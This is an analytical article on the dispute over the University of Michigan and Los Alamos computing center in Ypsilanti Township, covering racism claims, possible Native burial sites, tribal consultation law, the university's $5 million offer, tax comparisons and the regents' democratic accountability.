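For most residents the physical harm would probably be small, although the noise is still uncertain. The stronger case for an unequal burden is financial. Karen Lovejoy Roe, a township trustee, complained in 2025 that the university was moving into one of the county's lower-income communities, with a high proportion of Black and brown residents, without helping to pay for local services. She said the township was still recovering from the fall in property taxes after the 2008 financial crisis. Los Alamos plans to open its satellite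 campus in Ann Arbor, so many of the best-paid jobs could be there.

### Did the township have less say than other places?

The township had little say, but that is evidence of environmental racism only if the university treats whiter or richer communities better. The university is also exempt from zoning in Ann Arbor, where Rep. Jason Morgan made a similar complaint about its purchase of the Concordia campus. So the township can't easily show that the university reserves this treatment for communities like Ypsilanti.

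On the other hand, Concordia was already a college campus, and buying it did not bring a weapons laboratory to a neighborhood. The university would normally be expected to do more to involve nearby residents in a project this large, yet it held the first open house on its own campus, for its own community. Winters also says the university negotiated over the Willow Run land for 18 months without township officials' knowledge.

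Residents of a poorer community may also find it harder to use the existing channels for objecting, because they need time to attend regents' meetings in another city and money for lawyers and experts. This township has an unusually persistent attorney and attracted nearly 400 people to a meeting. Its objections have been noticed, but it has had trouble getting the university to change its plans.

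### Did race influence the choice?

The university says it chose the site to meet technical needs. In August 2025, its spokesperson Kay Jarvis cited the existing industrial zoning, wide roads and infrastructure. A year later, in a statement quoted by The Eastern Echo, the university added that the site allowed for "maximizing separation from neighboring homes and parks".

These reasons are believable, and access to high-voltage power lines is a real constraint, but they don't completely answer the charge of racism. Cheap land, industrial zoning and large power lines are more common in poorer communities, partly because richer ones have had the influence to keep industry out. A planner who looks only for those things can keep picking the same kinds of places without thinking about race. Whether to call the result racism depends on whether the word requires intent.

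There is no public evidence that the university intended to discriminate. No document released so far suggests that anyone there considered the neighbors' race, and Winters's remarks to Truthout include no proof of officials' motives. Under the US Constitution, someone who sues a public body for racial discrimination has to show that it was intentional, and an unequal result alone isn't enough. That may be why neither of the lawsuits Winters has threatened is a discrimination case. Brown's phrase "looks like environmental racism" is easier to defend, because it describes the university's behavior without attributing a motive.

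### What is known about burials?

The township raised the possibility of a Native American burial ground in August, according to the headline of a 28 August MLive story listed on the township's website. *Ypsilanti Township data center site is ‘highly archaeologically sensitive’* (Smotrich-Barr, 2026), the fullest account of the issue, quotes Winters as saying that the property was "home to Native American tribes for centuries" and that the township had known this for "many, many years".

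People who lived beside a river for centuries probably buried some of their dead nearby, but this doesn't show that they buried anyone on these 144 acres. In 2022, the township's planning commission provisionally approved a delivery depot on part of the same land, which is odd if officials already knew the land's history.

On 16 October the United Tribes of Michigan, an organization of the state's tribes, adopted Resolution No. 096 in support of the township. Giella quotes it as saying that tribes used the area for "river and trail travel throughout history" and that it "includes many sites of burials". The resolution backs the township's demand for consultation with the tribes before any development and, according to Smotrich-Barr, urges the university not to build until it has completed detailed archaeological assessments. It adds weight to the claim because tribes may know things about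 the area that aren't in state files. But the quoted passages are about the area and don't identify a grave on the site.

The university had already asked the state for advice. In September its project director, Rob Green, wrote to Scott Slagor, who manages cultural resource protection at Michigan's State Historic Preservation Office. Green said that residents had mentioned possible burial grounds but that the university had found no "direct evidence" of any. Slagor replied that an archaeological discovery was more likely because of the site's location and because the land was undeveloped. "This risk includes burials," he wrote, and he warned, "You absolutely do not want to hit remains during construction." He also noted that a neighboring property has "a recorded cemetery".

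Winters gave the emails to Michigan Public, and the preservation office confirmed them. They support his complaint that the university acted only after others "pressed the issue", since Green said that residents had raised it. But the university was also planning a study of historical and cultural resources, so it might have considered the issue eventually.

On 9 November, the Detroit Free Press and others ran headlines calling the site "highly archeologically sensitive", which is a slight overstatement. The preservation office used the phrase for the area around the Huron River, which includes the site, but a spokesperson said the office had not assessed the site itself. Slagor's advice was general guidance on how to start an assessment. In the published extracts, he didn't say whether the neighboring cemetery is Native American, and it could be a settlers' graveyard.

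The activist Leah Mills-Chapman went much further on the day of the vote, telling Fox 2 Detroit that the university was "trying to destroy our native burial grounds". Nobody has shown that the site contains burial grounds or that the university wants to destroy them. Slagor's emails do show that a state expert saw enough risk to recommend a proper check.

### How can land be sensitive if nobody has found anything?

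Archaeologists call land sensitive when they have reasons to expect remains there, even if nobody has dug. The reasons can include nearby finds, suitable soil, old maps and a river that people traveled on. Land that nobody has built on is more sensitive, because construction hasn't destroyed what may be underneath.

Often, nothing has been found in a place only because nobody has searched there. Michigan's State Historic Preservation Office warns in its *Archaeological Standards* that rural Michigan is under-surveyed and that the large surveys from the 1970s were less rigorous than today's. For this reason, it does not let archaeologists use statistical models to exclude parts of a project from a survey. It also notes that past surveys concentrated on river valleys, which has biased expectations about where sites are. Some of the Huron valley's reputation for archaeological sites may therefore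 come from where archaeologists have looked, although people also had good reasons to live beside a river.

This makes the university's reassurance rather weak. It said in a statement on 30 October that there was "no evidence of archeological artifacts or culturally-sensitive materials found at the project site", but the surveys behind that statement were not archaeological. People who check a site for wetlands or pollution have no reason to look for stone tools. The university's staff couldn't simply look up the state's records either, because the preservation office shares its site data only with qualified archaeologists. According to separate Michigan SHPO guidance, those archaeologists must keep the locations from the public to protect the sites.

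### What would a survey involve?

An archaeologist would start by checking records. Michigan SHPO's *Methodological Standards Brief Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for a search of the state's site file and other background research covering a mile around the project. The sensitivity assessment can also use aerial photographs and oral histories from tribes and landowners.

The next step is fieldwork. On bare ground, archaeologists walk in lines no more than 15 meters apart and look for objects on the surface. Where plants or leaves hide most of the soil, as they would on much of this wooded site, the archaeologists dig round holes at the same spacing, each about 40 centimeters wide and reaching at least 10 centimeters into the subsoil. They sift the dirt through a quarter-inch screen, and if they find something, they dig more holes 5 meters apart to locate the edges of the archaeological site.

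At that spacing, all 144 acres would need about 2,600 holes. If each person dug 20 a day, a crew of six would finish in a little over four weeks. The 25 or so acres that the university may build on would need only about 450, but trenches, roads and the substation would disturb more land than the building. The digging would be a minor expense for a $1.25 billion project.

Finding nothing would be reassuring but wouldn't rule out graves. Holes of that size would sample less than 0.1 percent of the ground. They are good for finding old villages and camps, where people left tools and waste over a wide area, but a single grave could easily lie between two holes or below the bottom of one. Ground-penetrating radar and tribal knowledge could help in checking the places where burials are most likely.

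By 30 October the university was "engaging" an archaeologist to consult the state, and no fieldwork has been reported since. Winter may now delay it, because the preservation office doesn't accept ordinary fieldwork in snow-covered or frozen ground, and the university's site studies are due to finish in March. Some winter work is possible. Heartsong Archaeology dug 155 shovel tests for another project's survey, which it did in December, February and March, but most of that project was tilled farmland with good visibility. At Textile Road, a thorough survey may have to wait until spring. That would still leave time before construction starts in late 2027, though the university hopes to finish the design by July.

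The university has a practical reason not to hurry, because changing a building's location during planning costs much less than stopping contractors who have already started work. If a construction crew uncovers human remains in Michigan, it must stop work at that spot and call the police. The preservation office recommends having a written plan for such discoveries before fieldwork begins.

### Does federal law require consultation with tribes?

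The law most likely to apply is Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act of 1966. Before a federal agency funds or licenses a project, it must consider the effects on historic places. These can include places of religious and cultural importance to a tribe, and the agency must consult any tribe that attaches such importance to them. NATHPO (2026), the association of tribal preservation officers, stresses that these duties come from Congress and not just from regulations.

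Section 106 applies only to an "undertaking". Federal regulations in the eCFR define this as a project that a federal agency at least partly funds or has jurisdiction over, including projects carried out on an agency's behalf and those that need a federal permit or approval. Michigan's $100 million grant is state money, so it wouldn't be enough to make the computing center an undertaking.

One can reasonably argue that the center already qualifies. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *University of Michigan, Lab to jointly develop Michigan-based AI research center* (2024) described it as a joint project from the start. The university still calls the larger building a "Federal Research Facility" on its project page and lists a contribution from the laboratory there. The laboratory has already helped indirectly with the design.

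The argument against is stronger for now. Los Alamos hasn't committed, and the university would own the building. Agencies can generally help plan a project before they finish a Section 106 review. According to the eCFR, the review is the duty of the federal agency, not its partner, so the township has little to challenge in court until an agency makes a decision.

A wetland permit probably wouldn't change this, because Michigan's environment department issues such permits under authority that the federal government has handed to the state. The definition of an undertaking in *54 U.S.C. § 300320* includes projects under state regulation "pursuant to a delegation". But the regulations omit that category, and the duty to review arises only when a federal agency is about to spend money or issue a license. If Dingell's bill became law, the center might need a permit from the Department of Energy,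 and that permit would clearly qualify.

Timing is the biggest problem for the tribes. According to the Permitting Dashboard, a federal website, an agency must complete the review before it approves spending on the project. But Grasso says Los Alamos can't contribute until the building is nearly finished. If the laboratory also waited until then to start the review, the university would have built on the burial ground before the laboratory considered the effects.

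The university would take a risk by relying on that gap. The same act generally bars agencies from assisting an applicant who has deliberately damaged a historic place to avoid a review. A lease may not count as assistance, and the motive may be impossible to prove. Still, a university that wants a federal tenant for decades has good reason to do the archaeology first.

If the center is really a federal project, that helps opponents in this dispute, though not in the one over zoning. Winters's claim that "This is Los Alamos" strengthens the case for consulting tribes. But a Section 106 review wouldn't give the tribes a veto. *Section 106*, a guide from the association of state preservation officers (NCSHPO), calls it "a consultation process, not an approval process". A federal agency could listen to the tribes, agree to move a building or record what was there, and go ahead with the project.

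The rules may also become weaker before Los Alamos makes a decision. On 24 July the federal council that oversees Section 106 voted 16–5 to advance a rewrite of them, according to Turtle Talk's *ACHP Moving to Dramatically Weaken Section 106 Tribal Consultation* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the draft changes nearly every section and describes the review as purely "procedural". The tribal officers' association is concerned about how the draft treats tribal knowledge and how agencies could end a review. In mid-August the proposal was still under White House review and had not opened for public comment.

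Another federal law, the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act, requires universities to return ancestral remains in their collections. The University of Michigan commits to doing so in its *Statement on Native American Ancestral Human Remains and Objects* (2024). But the act's rules on new discoveries cover only federal and tribal land, so they wouldn't require consultation before construction at Textile Road.

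For now, consultation depends mostly on the university's own promise to contact "the appropriate Tribal Nations". Slagor suggested starting with nearby tribes, but that could leave out people with a strong connection to the land. The Wyandot, for example, had a reservation farther down the Huron River until the 1840s, when the US government removed them west, and the Wyandotte Nation is now based in Oklahoma.

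## Was the decision undemocratic, and could money make up for it?

The University of Michigan has offered the Ypsilanti area $5 million over five years alongside the computing center, but township officials don't want the money. The offer is small compared with the taxes a private owner of the same building would pay. But the township had rejected any payment months before it knew the amount, because it objects to how the university made the decision. The regents are elected and have the authority to spend the university's money, but they were deciding for a township with about half a percent of Michigan's people, who can do very little to hold them to account.

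### What the university is offering

Domenico Grasso, then the university's president, announced the money on the day of the vote. Giella reports that it would go through the university's Community Partnership Program, and Michigan Public reports that the university would work out the priorities with township and other local leaders. The regents seem to have approved the building and the money together, since Ypsilanti Township lists their motion as a "Community Partnership and Investment Resolution".

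The offer comes to $1 million a year, or about $18 for each of the township's 55,000 residents. The full $5 million is 0.4 percent of the project's cost. The township might not get all of it. Michigan Public says the money is for projects in the township, but Giella says it is for the greater Ypsilanti area. If the township's residents shared it equally with the City of Ypsilanti's roughly 20,000 residents, each person would get about $13 a year.

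The timing is a bigger problem than the amount. A five-year program starting in November 2026 would end in November 2031, and the university plans to open the center that fall. Unless the university renewed the program, the money would run out just as the center began operating.

The university has also issued a Responsible Development Pledge. According to the University of Michigan, it covers paying for the project's infrastructure, protecting electricity customers, protecting water and natural resources, and supporting Michigan jobs and communities. Most of this amounts to a promise not to leave other people with the bill, which is worth having but isn't compensation. It is also the university's own promise, and a contract with the township would be much harder to drop. (Governor Gretchen Whitmer had asked data centers in July to sign a responsibility pledge, which Supervisor Brenda Stumbo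 called "too little too late", according to WXYZ.)

### How does it compare with taxes and services?

Michigan taxes property on at most half its market value, at a rate given in mills, or dollars per $1,000 of taxable value. Suppose local taxes on business property in the township total 60 mills, 12 of which go to the township government. The real rates change from year to year, but these are close enough for a rough comparison.

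| If a private owner had | Assumed market value | Yearly tax to the township government | Yearly tax to all local bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare land | $6.7 million | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| A delivery depot like the one planned in 2022 | $40 million | $240,000 | $1.2 million |
| The center, valued at half its construction budget | $393 million | $2.4 million | $12 million |
| The center, valued at its full construction budget | $785 million | $4.7 million | $24 million |

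The university's $1 million a year is far more than the township government would collect on empty land and probably more than it would have collected from the depot, but much less than a private owner of the center would pay in tax. The third row is more realistic than the fourth, because a specialized building usually sells for less than it cost and developers often negotiate tax breaks. Tax would also continue after 2031, and the township could spend its share as it liked.

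The township's clearest financial claim is for police and fire services. Its attorney, Doug Winters, complained in 2025 that the university would "not pay one dime" for them, and Stumbo told Planet Detroit that the township had asked for that funding as part of the project. Rep. Debbie Dingell called it her biggest concern at the time. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the center would need, but keeping one extra firefighter or officer on duty around the clock takes about five employees and costs perhaps $650,000 a year. The offer would cover one such post until 2031, with some money left over.

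The township might get some state money in any case. Under a 1977 law, Michigan makes grants to local governments for fire protection at state-owned buildings, including university buildings. The legislature sets the funding each year, and the grants don't cover police.

The university is more generous to its home city. *U-M contributes over $32M to Ann Arbor, local communities* (Love and Whitehouse, 2026) reports that it provided more than $32 million to Ann Arbor in fiscal 2025 and an average of $22.8 million a year over five years. That average is about $190 per resident, ten times what the township would get per resident. The comparison isn't fully fair, because Ann Arbor has to serve a whole campus and some of the money may be payment for services the university uses. Still, the university can make large, regular payments to a city that can't tax it.

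### Why did officials refuse?

In July, four months before Grasso made the offer, Winters told residents that the township was done negotiating and that the only benefit it wanted was for the university to "get the hell out", according to WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township officials vow to fight to stop U-M/Los Alamos center* (2026). At the same meeting he said the township was "not a commodity to be purchased".

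Winters made the same argument when he later asked about the price of democracy. If the university takes away residents' say over their community, it wrongs them, apart from any noise or expense, and it can't undo that wrong by paying for a playground. He listed democracy with clean air and ancestral land as things that officials should not sell.

That is reasonably consistent with the township's earlier request for police and fire money. A township can ask a new neighbor to pay for the services it uses without approving of the neighbor. The university responded to the request with something closer to a gift. Officials who took it could expect the university to cite it as evidence of partnership, while the cost of services would remain.

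Distrust also gave Stumbo reason to discount new promises from the university. She wrote in June 2025 that the university had committed to community benefits and 200 jobs when it first described the project. A year later she told WEMU that "it all sounded good when it started", but that what she regards as lies had turned her from a supporter into an opponent (*Fight over U-M/Los Alamos Center keeps rolling*, 2026).

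The township may not have lost much money by refusing. Nothing published so far makes the $5 million depend on its consent, so the university could still spend the money through local charities or the city. But officials did give up the chance to bargain for a larger and permanent payment.

### The democratic objection

The township's complaint is roughly that people who have to live with the burdens of a decision should have a real say in it. The center's local burdens would fall mostly on the township. Its elected board unanimously opposed the center on 31 March, after 19 public comments according to The Sun Times News (2026), and the regents approved it anyway. On this argument, the regents imposed the center on residents who had refused it through the only government that represents them alone.

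Regent Paul Brown, who cast the only no vote, accepts most of this. He told WEMU's *One incumbent and five newcomers on the ballot* (2026) that the board was violating its "core responsibility as a public institution" to listen to the public and, "when possible", do what it wants. President Grasso had set a similar standard early in 2026, when he told the regents that the goal was a location that advanced the research while "also reflecting the priorities and concerns of the surrounding community" (University of Michigan minutes, 2026). The site doesn't meet that standard, because the township's board had unanimously rejected it.

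The weak point is the idea that those affected should decide, which political theorists call the all-affected principle. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin points out that this principle, taken seriously, gives a say to a huge number of people. Here it would include patients who might benefit from the research, every DTE customer, and arguably anyone whom a nuclear weapon could kill or protect. The township's residents are affected more than most of these people, which is a good reason to give their views extra weight but not obviously a reason to give them a veto.

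### The case for the regents' authority

The regents' defenders can also appeal to democracy. Voters across Michigan elect the board, and the state constitution puts it in charge of the university. Committees of the state House and Senate backed the project too, approving the $100 million grant in December 2024, and the governor's office promoted it. If the research succeeds, people all over the state would benefit. If every township could refuse whatever its residents disliked, Michigan would struggle to find a place for a prison, a power line or a sewage plant.

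This is a good argument against an automatic local veto. It is less convincing as a defense of this particular decision.

Most of the center is for a national purpose rather than a statewide one. Congress answers to voters on nuclear weapons, but it hasn't paid for the center, and the regents have no special authority to judge how much computing the US arsenal needs.

Local vetoes are also most worrying when every possible host would refuse. The university hasn't shown that every host would refuse a computing center, which doesn't have to be near its users.

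The regents are also hard for township voters to hold accountable. Party conventions, rather than primary voters, choose the nominees, according to Ballotpedia's *Michigan State Board of Regents election, 2026*, and the winners serve eight-year terms. In November the second-placed winner finished more than 260,000 votes ahead of the nearest loser, according to The Arab American News' *Amir Makled and Shereef Akeel win seats on U-M and WSU boards* (2026). That margin is nearly five times the township's total population.

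Residents could in theory persuade the rest of the state to elect opponents of the center, but winning a majority of the board would take years. Voters fill two of its eight seats every two years. Even if both of November's winners opposed the center and opponents won every race after that, they would hold only half the board after the 2028 election. They would not have a majority until January 2031, a few months before the center is due to open.

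The township board's mandate isn't perfect either, because voters elected its members in November 2024, a month before the university announced the project. Residents have therefore never voted on the center at either level. But it is reasonable to trust the board as a guide to local opinion, because its members live in the township, meet residents constantly, and can lose their seats over this in 2028.

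### Did the election change anything?

Brown and Jordan Acker held the two seats up for election on 3 November. Brown won another term, but Acker was not on the ballot. Amir Makled, a civil rights attorney from Dearborn, had beaten him for the Democratic nomination at the party's convention, according to Michigan Public's *Meet the candidates running for the U-M Board of Regents* (2026).

| Candidate | Party | Share of votes | Known position on the center |
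|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Brown | Democratic | 27.2% (elected) | Opposed the site and later voted no |
| Amir Makled | Democratic | 25.5% (elected) | None found |
| Michael Schostak | Republican | 22% | None found |
| Lena Epstein | Republican | 22% | None found |

The vote shares come from WEMU's *Democrats Paul Brown and Amir Makled elected to U-M Board of Regents* (2026). They look low because each voter could choose two candidates, so about half the people who voted probably chose Brown.

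There is little reason to treat his first place as a verdict on the center. The campaign was mostly about the cost of attending the university. Brown was also running on free tuition for many Michigan students and on lawsuits against the Trump administration, and plenty of people vote for regents by party. Makled had campaigned against the university's surveillance of student protesters and its compliance with the administration. After winning, he said universities "must answer to the people", which sounds promising for the township but isn't a position on a computing center.

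Opponents who accused the board of rushing the vote before new regents arrived were therefore referring to only one new regent, Makled. If Makled had replaced Acker in time and voted no, the result would have been 6–2.

The complaint about timing is stronger in other respects. The regents could have voted in the spring, with the environmental studies finished, a new university president in office and Jocelyn Benson, who supports a moratorium, as governor. Winters told Michigan Public that going ahead showed contempt for both Benson and local officials. "Contempt" is too strong, since a governor-elect has no power yet and the regents don't answer to the governor. The university had some reason to act quickly, because it wants to start hiring contractors in the first half of 2027. But a vote in April would still have left more than six months before construction.

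### How united is the township?

Opponents have filled public meetings about the project. When the township held an information session in January, the seats were taken within 12 hours and more than 300 people joined the waiting list, according to The Eastern Echo (2026). In August, Stumbo told CBS News, "I haven't met anybody who wants this" (*University of Michigan chooses Ypsilanti Township site*). She was exaggerating, but few people seem to support the project publicly.

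Opinion was more mixed at the start. When the regents approved the purchase of the 124 acres in June 2025, Monica Ross-Williams, a township resident, told WXYZ that the center was "an opportunity to bring jobs to our township". She wanted the jobs written into a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer makes specific promises to local people, and wanted someone to enforce it. Another resident, Priscilla Creswell, replied that such projects usually bring in specialists who live elsewhere. Vidhya Aravind, an organizer of the Stop the Data Center campaign, made the same prediction about the 200 research jobs in an interview for *Growing community concern over planned data center in Ypsilanti Township* (Longoria, 2025).

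A year later the main local dispute was over tactics. Justin Hodge, a Washtenaw County commissioner, wrote on Facebook that people should tone down their rhetoric and that local officials had no authority to stop the center. He told WEMU that he opposed the center, especially the Los Alamos part, but would try to get something for residents if it was going to be built anyway. Winters responded with a letter about Hodge's "erroneous and fallacious statements". The township published the letter with many attachments.

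Hodge had a point, because the township's legal position is weak and a community that refuses to discuss terms may end up with the center and no agreement. But Winters was also right that a local government that starts discussing terms signals to the university, and perhaps to a judge, that it expects to lose. The township could have fought the project while the county asked what the university would pay. Instead, Hodge and Winters argued in public. In August, Hodge was still clear that residents did not support the center.

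Nobody appears to have published a poll of township residents, though one would cost much less than a lawsuit. A random sample of 400 people would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and would be a far better guide to local opinion than the 400 who chose to attend the panel in November. Pollsters could also ask whether residents would accept the center without the weapons research, or at Willow Run, or with a permanent payment for services. Nobody has asked this systematically, and public meetings can't show which residents would accept which change.

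### Does paying communities work?

The best-known study of this problem comes from Switzerland. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 people around Wolfenschiessen, a village the authorities were considering for a nuclear waste repository. They published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). At first, 50.8 percent said they would vote to accept the repository. When the interviewers asked the same people again, adding that the Swiss parliament would pay every resident of the host community a yearly sum, support dropped to 24.6 percent.

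The interviewers offered respondents large sums, between $2,175 and $6,525 per person per year, but those offered more were no more willing to accept. When the interviewers raised the offer for those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the payment had crowded out a sense of civic duty. Many residents had been willing to accept the waste because it had to go somewhere and their area was suitable. Once they were offered money, accepting the waste looked like selling their safety. The economists also considered whether people took a large offer as a sign that the waste was very dangerous, and found little support for that.

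This result calls for caution because the offers were hypothetical, and everyone heard the question without money first, so some may have taken the second question as the opening of a negotiation. Later votes also complicate the story. The village's own voters supported the repository, with payments to the municipality attached, but the wider canton of Nidwalden blocked it in referendums in 1995 and 2002. That is nearly the reverse of Ypsilanti Township, where the statewide body backed the project despite the local government's opposition.

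Payment doesn't always backfire. In a survey of Americans reported in *Mitigation and Benefits Measures as Policy Tools for Siting Potentially Hazardous Facilities* (2001), Hank Jenkins-Smith and Howard Kunreuther found that payment did more to win acceptance for a landfill or a prison than for a nuclear waste repository. The form of payment also matters. In *Compensating for Public Harms* (2002), Carol Mansfield, George Van Houtven and Joel Huber argue that people often prefer public goods, such as parks or services, to cash, partly because cash feels more like a bribe.

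On that evidence the university chose a sensible form of payment, since its money would go to community projects. People differ on whether the center is more like a landfill or a nuclear waste repository. It would hold no nuclear material, and a neighbor who mainly fears noise or higher bills could reasonably accept compensation. A neighbor like Cory Lakatos, who objects on religious grounds to living beside weapons research, probably couldn't. He told Truthout he would consider moving away.

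The Swiss result may explain some of the anger at the offer, but it doesn't explain the township's opposition. An offer of money can reduce people's willingness to accept a project only if they have some to begin with, and by November the township's board had been on record against the center for almost eight months. If there was a time when money could have helped, it was in 2025, when Stumbo was asking for police and fire funding and residents like Ross-Williams were talking about an enforceable agreement.

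The controversy over data centers is too new for much research of this kind, but the same county has a useful case. In September 2025, Saline Township's board refused to rezone land for the huge data center now called The Barn. The developer and landowners sued, and within weeks the township settled, letting the project go ahead in return for about $14 million in local payments, the largest part for fire departments. That was 0.3 percent of the project's original cost, which WXYZ puts at $4.8 billion, so the university's offer is slightly better by that measure. But Saline Township has only about 2,300 people, so the settlement is worth roughly $6,000 per resident, compared with $91 in Ypsilanti Township, though some of the money is for departments that also serve other places. The developer will also owe property tax, even after an abatement.

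The payments didn't make The Barn popular, and residents kept protesting after the settlement. But the settlement put obligations into a court judgment, which no one in Ypsilanti Township has. Saline Township could get those terms because it had zoning power to give up.

Some companies have started to offer more without being sued. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would no longer ask local governments to cut its property taxes when it builds a data center. The university could match this by signing a contract to make a yearly payment in place of tax, set by a formula, for as long as the center operates. That would address the township's complaint about services, but not the complaint about consent.

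### Could the university find a willing community?

Brown thinks so. He told WEMU in August that the neighbors must feel "adequately informed and supportive". Taken literally, that test would let a few determined people block any project. A vote by the host community's elected board, or by its residents, would be more workable.

Asking for volunteers has worked for much less attractive projects. In 2010, Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities to volunteer as possible hosts for the country's used nuclear fuel, and 22 did. In 2024 it chose a site in Ontario after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both said they were willing. The process took 14 years and included generous payments, but finding a site for a computing center should be much faster because it doesn't require a particular kind of rock.

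The University of Michigan did almost the opposite, picking land in its home county before meeting with the township. A statewide invitation might have attracted a town that wanted the construction work and prestige, but other communities might also have balked once they learned about the weapons research.

Moving now would cost less than one might expect, because the university spent the 16 months from January 2025 to April 2026 on what its timeline calls "site-agnostic design", meaning plans that would suit any site. It could also resell the Textile Road land, which cost $6.7 million. The bigger drawback would be a delay of perhaps a year or two while it found and studied another site.
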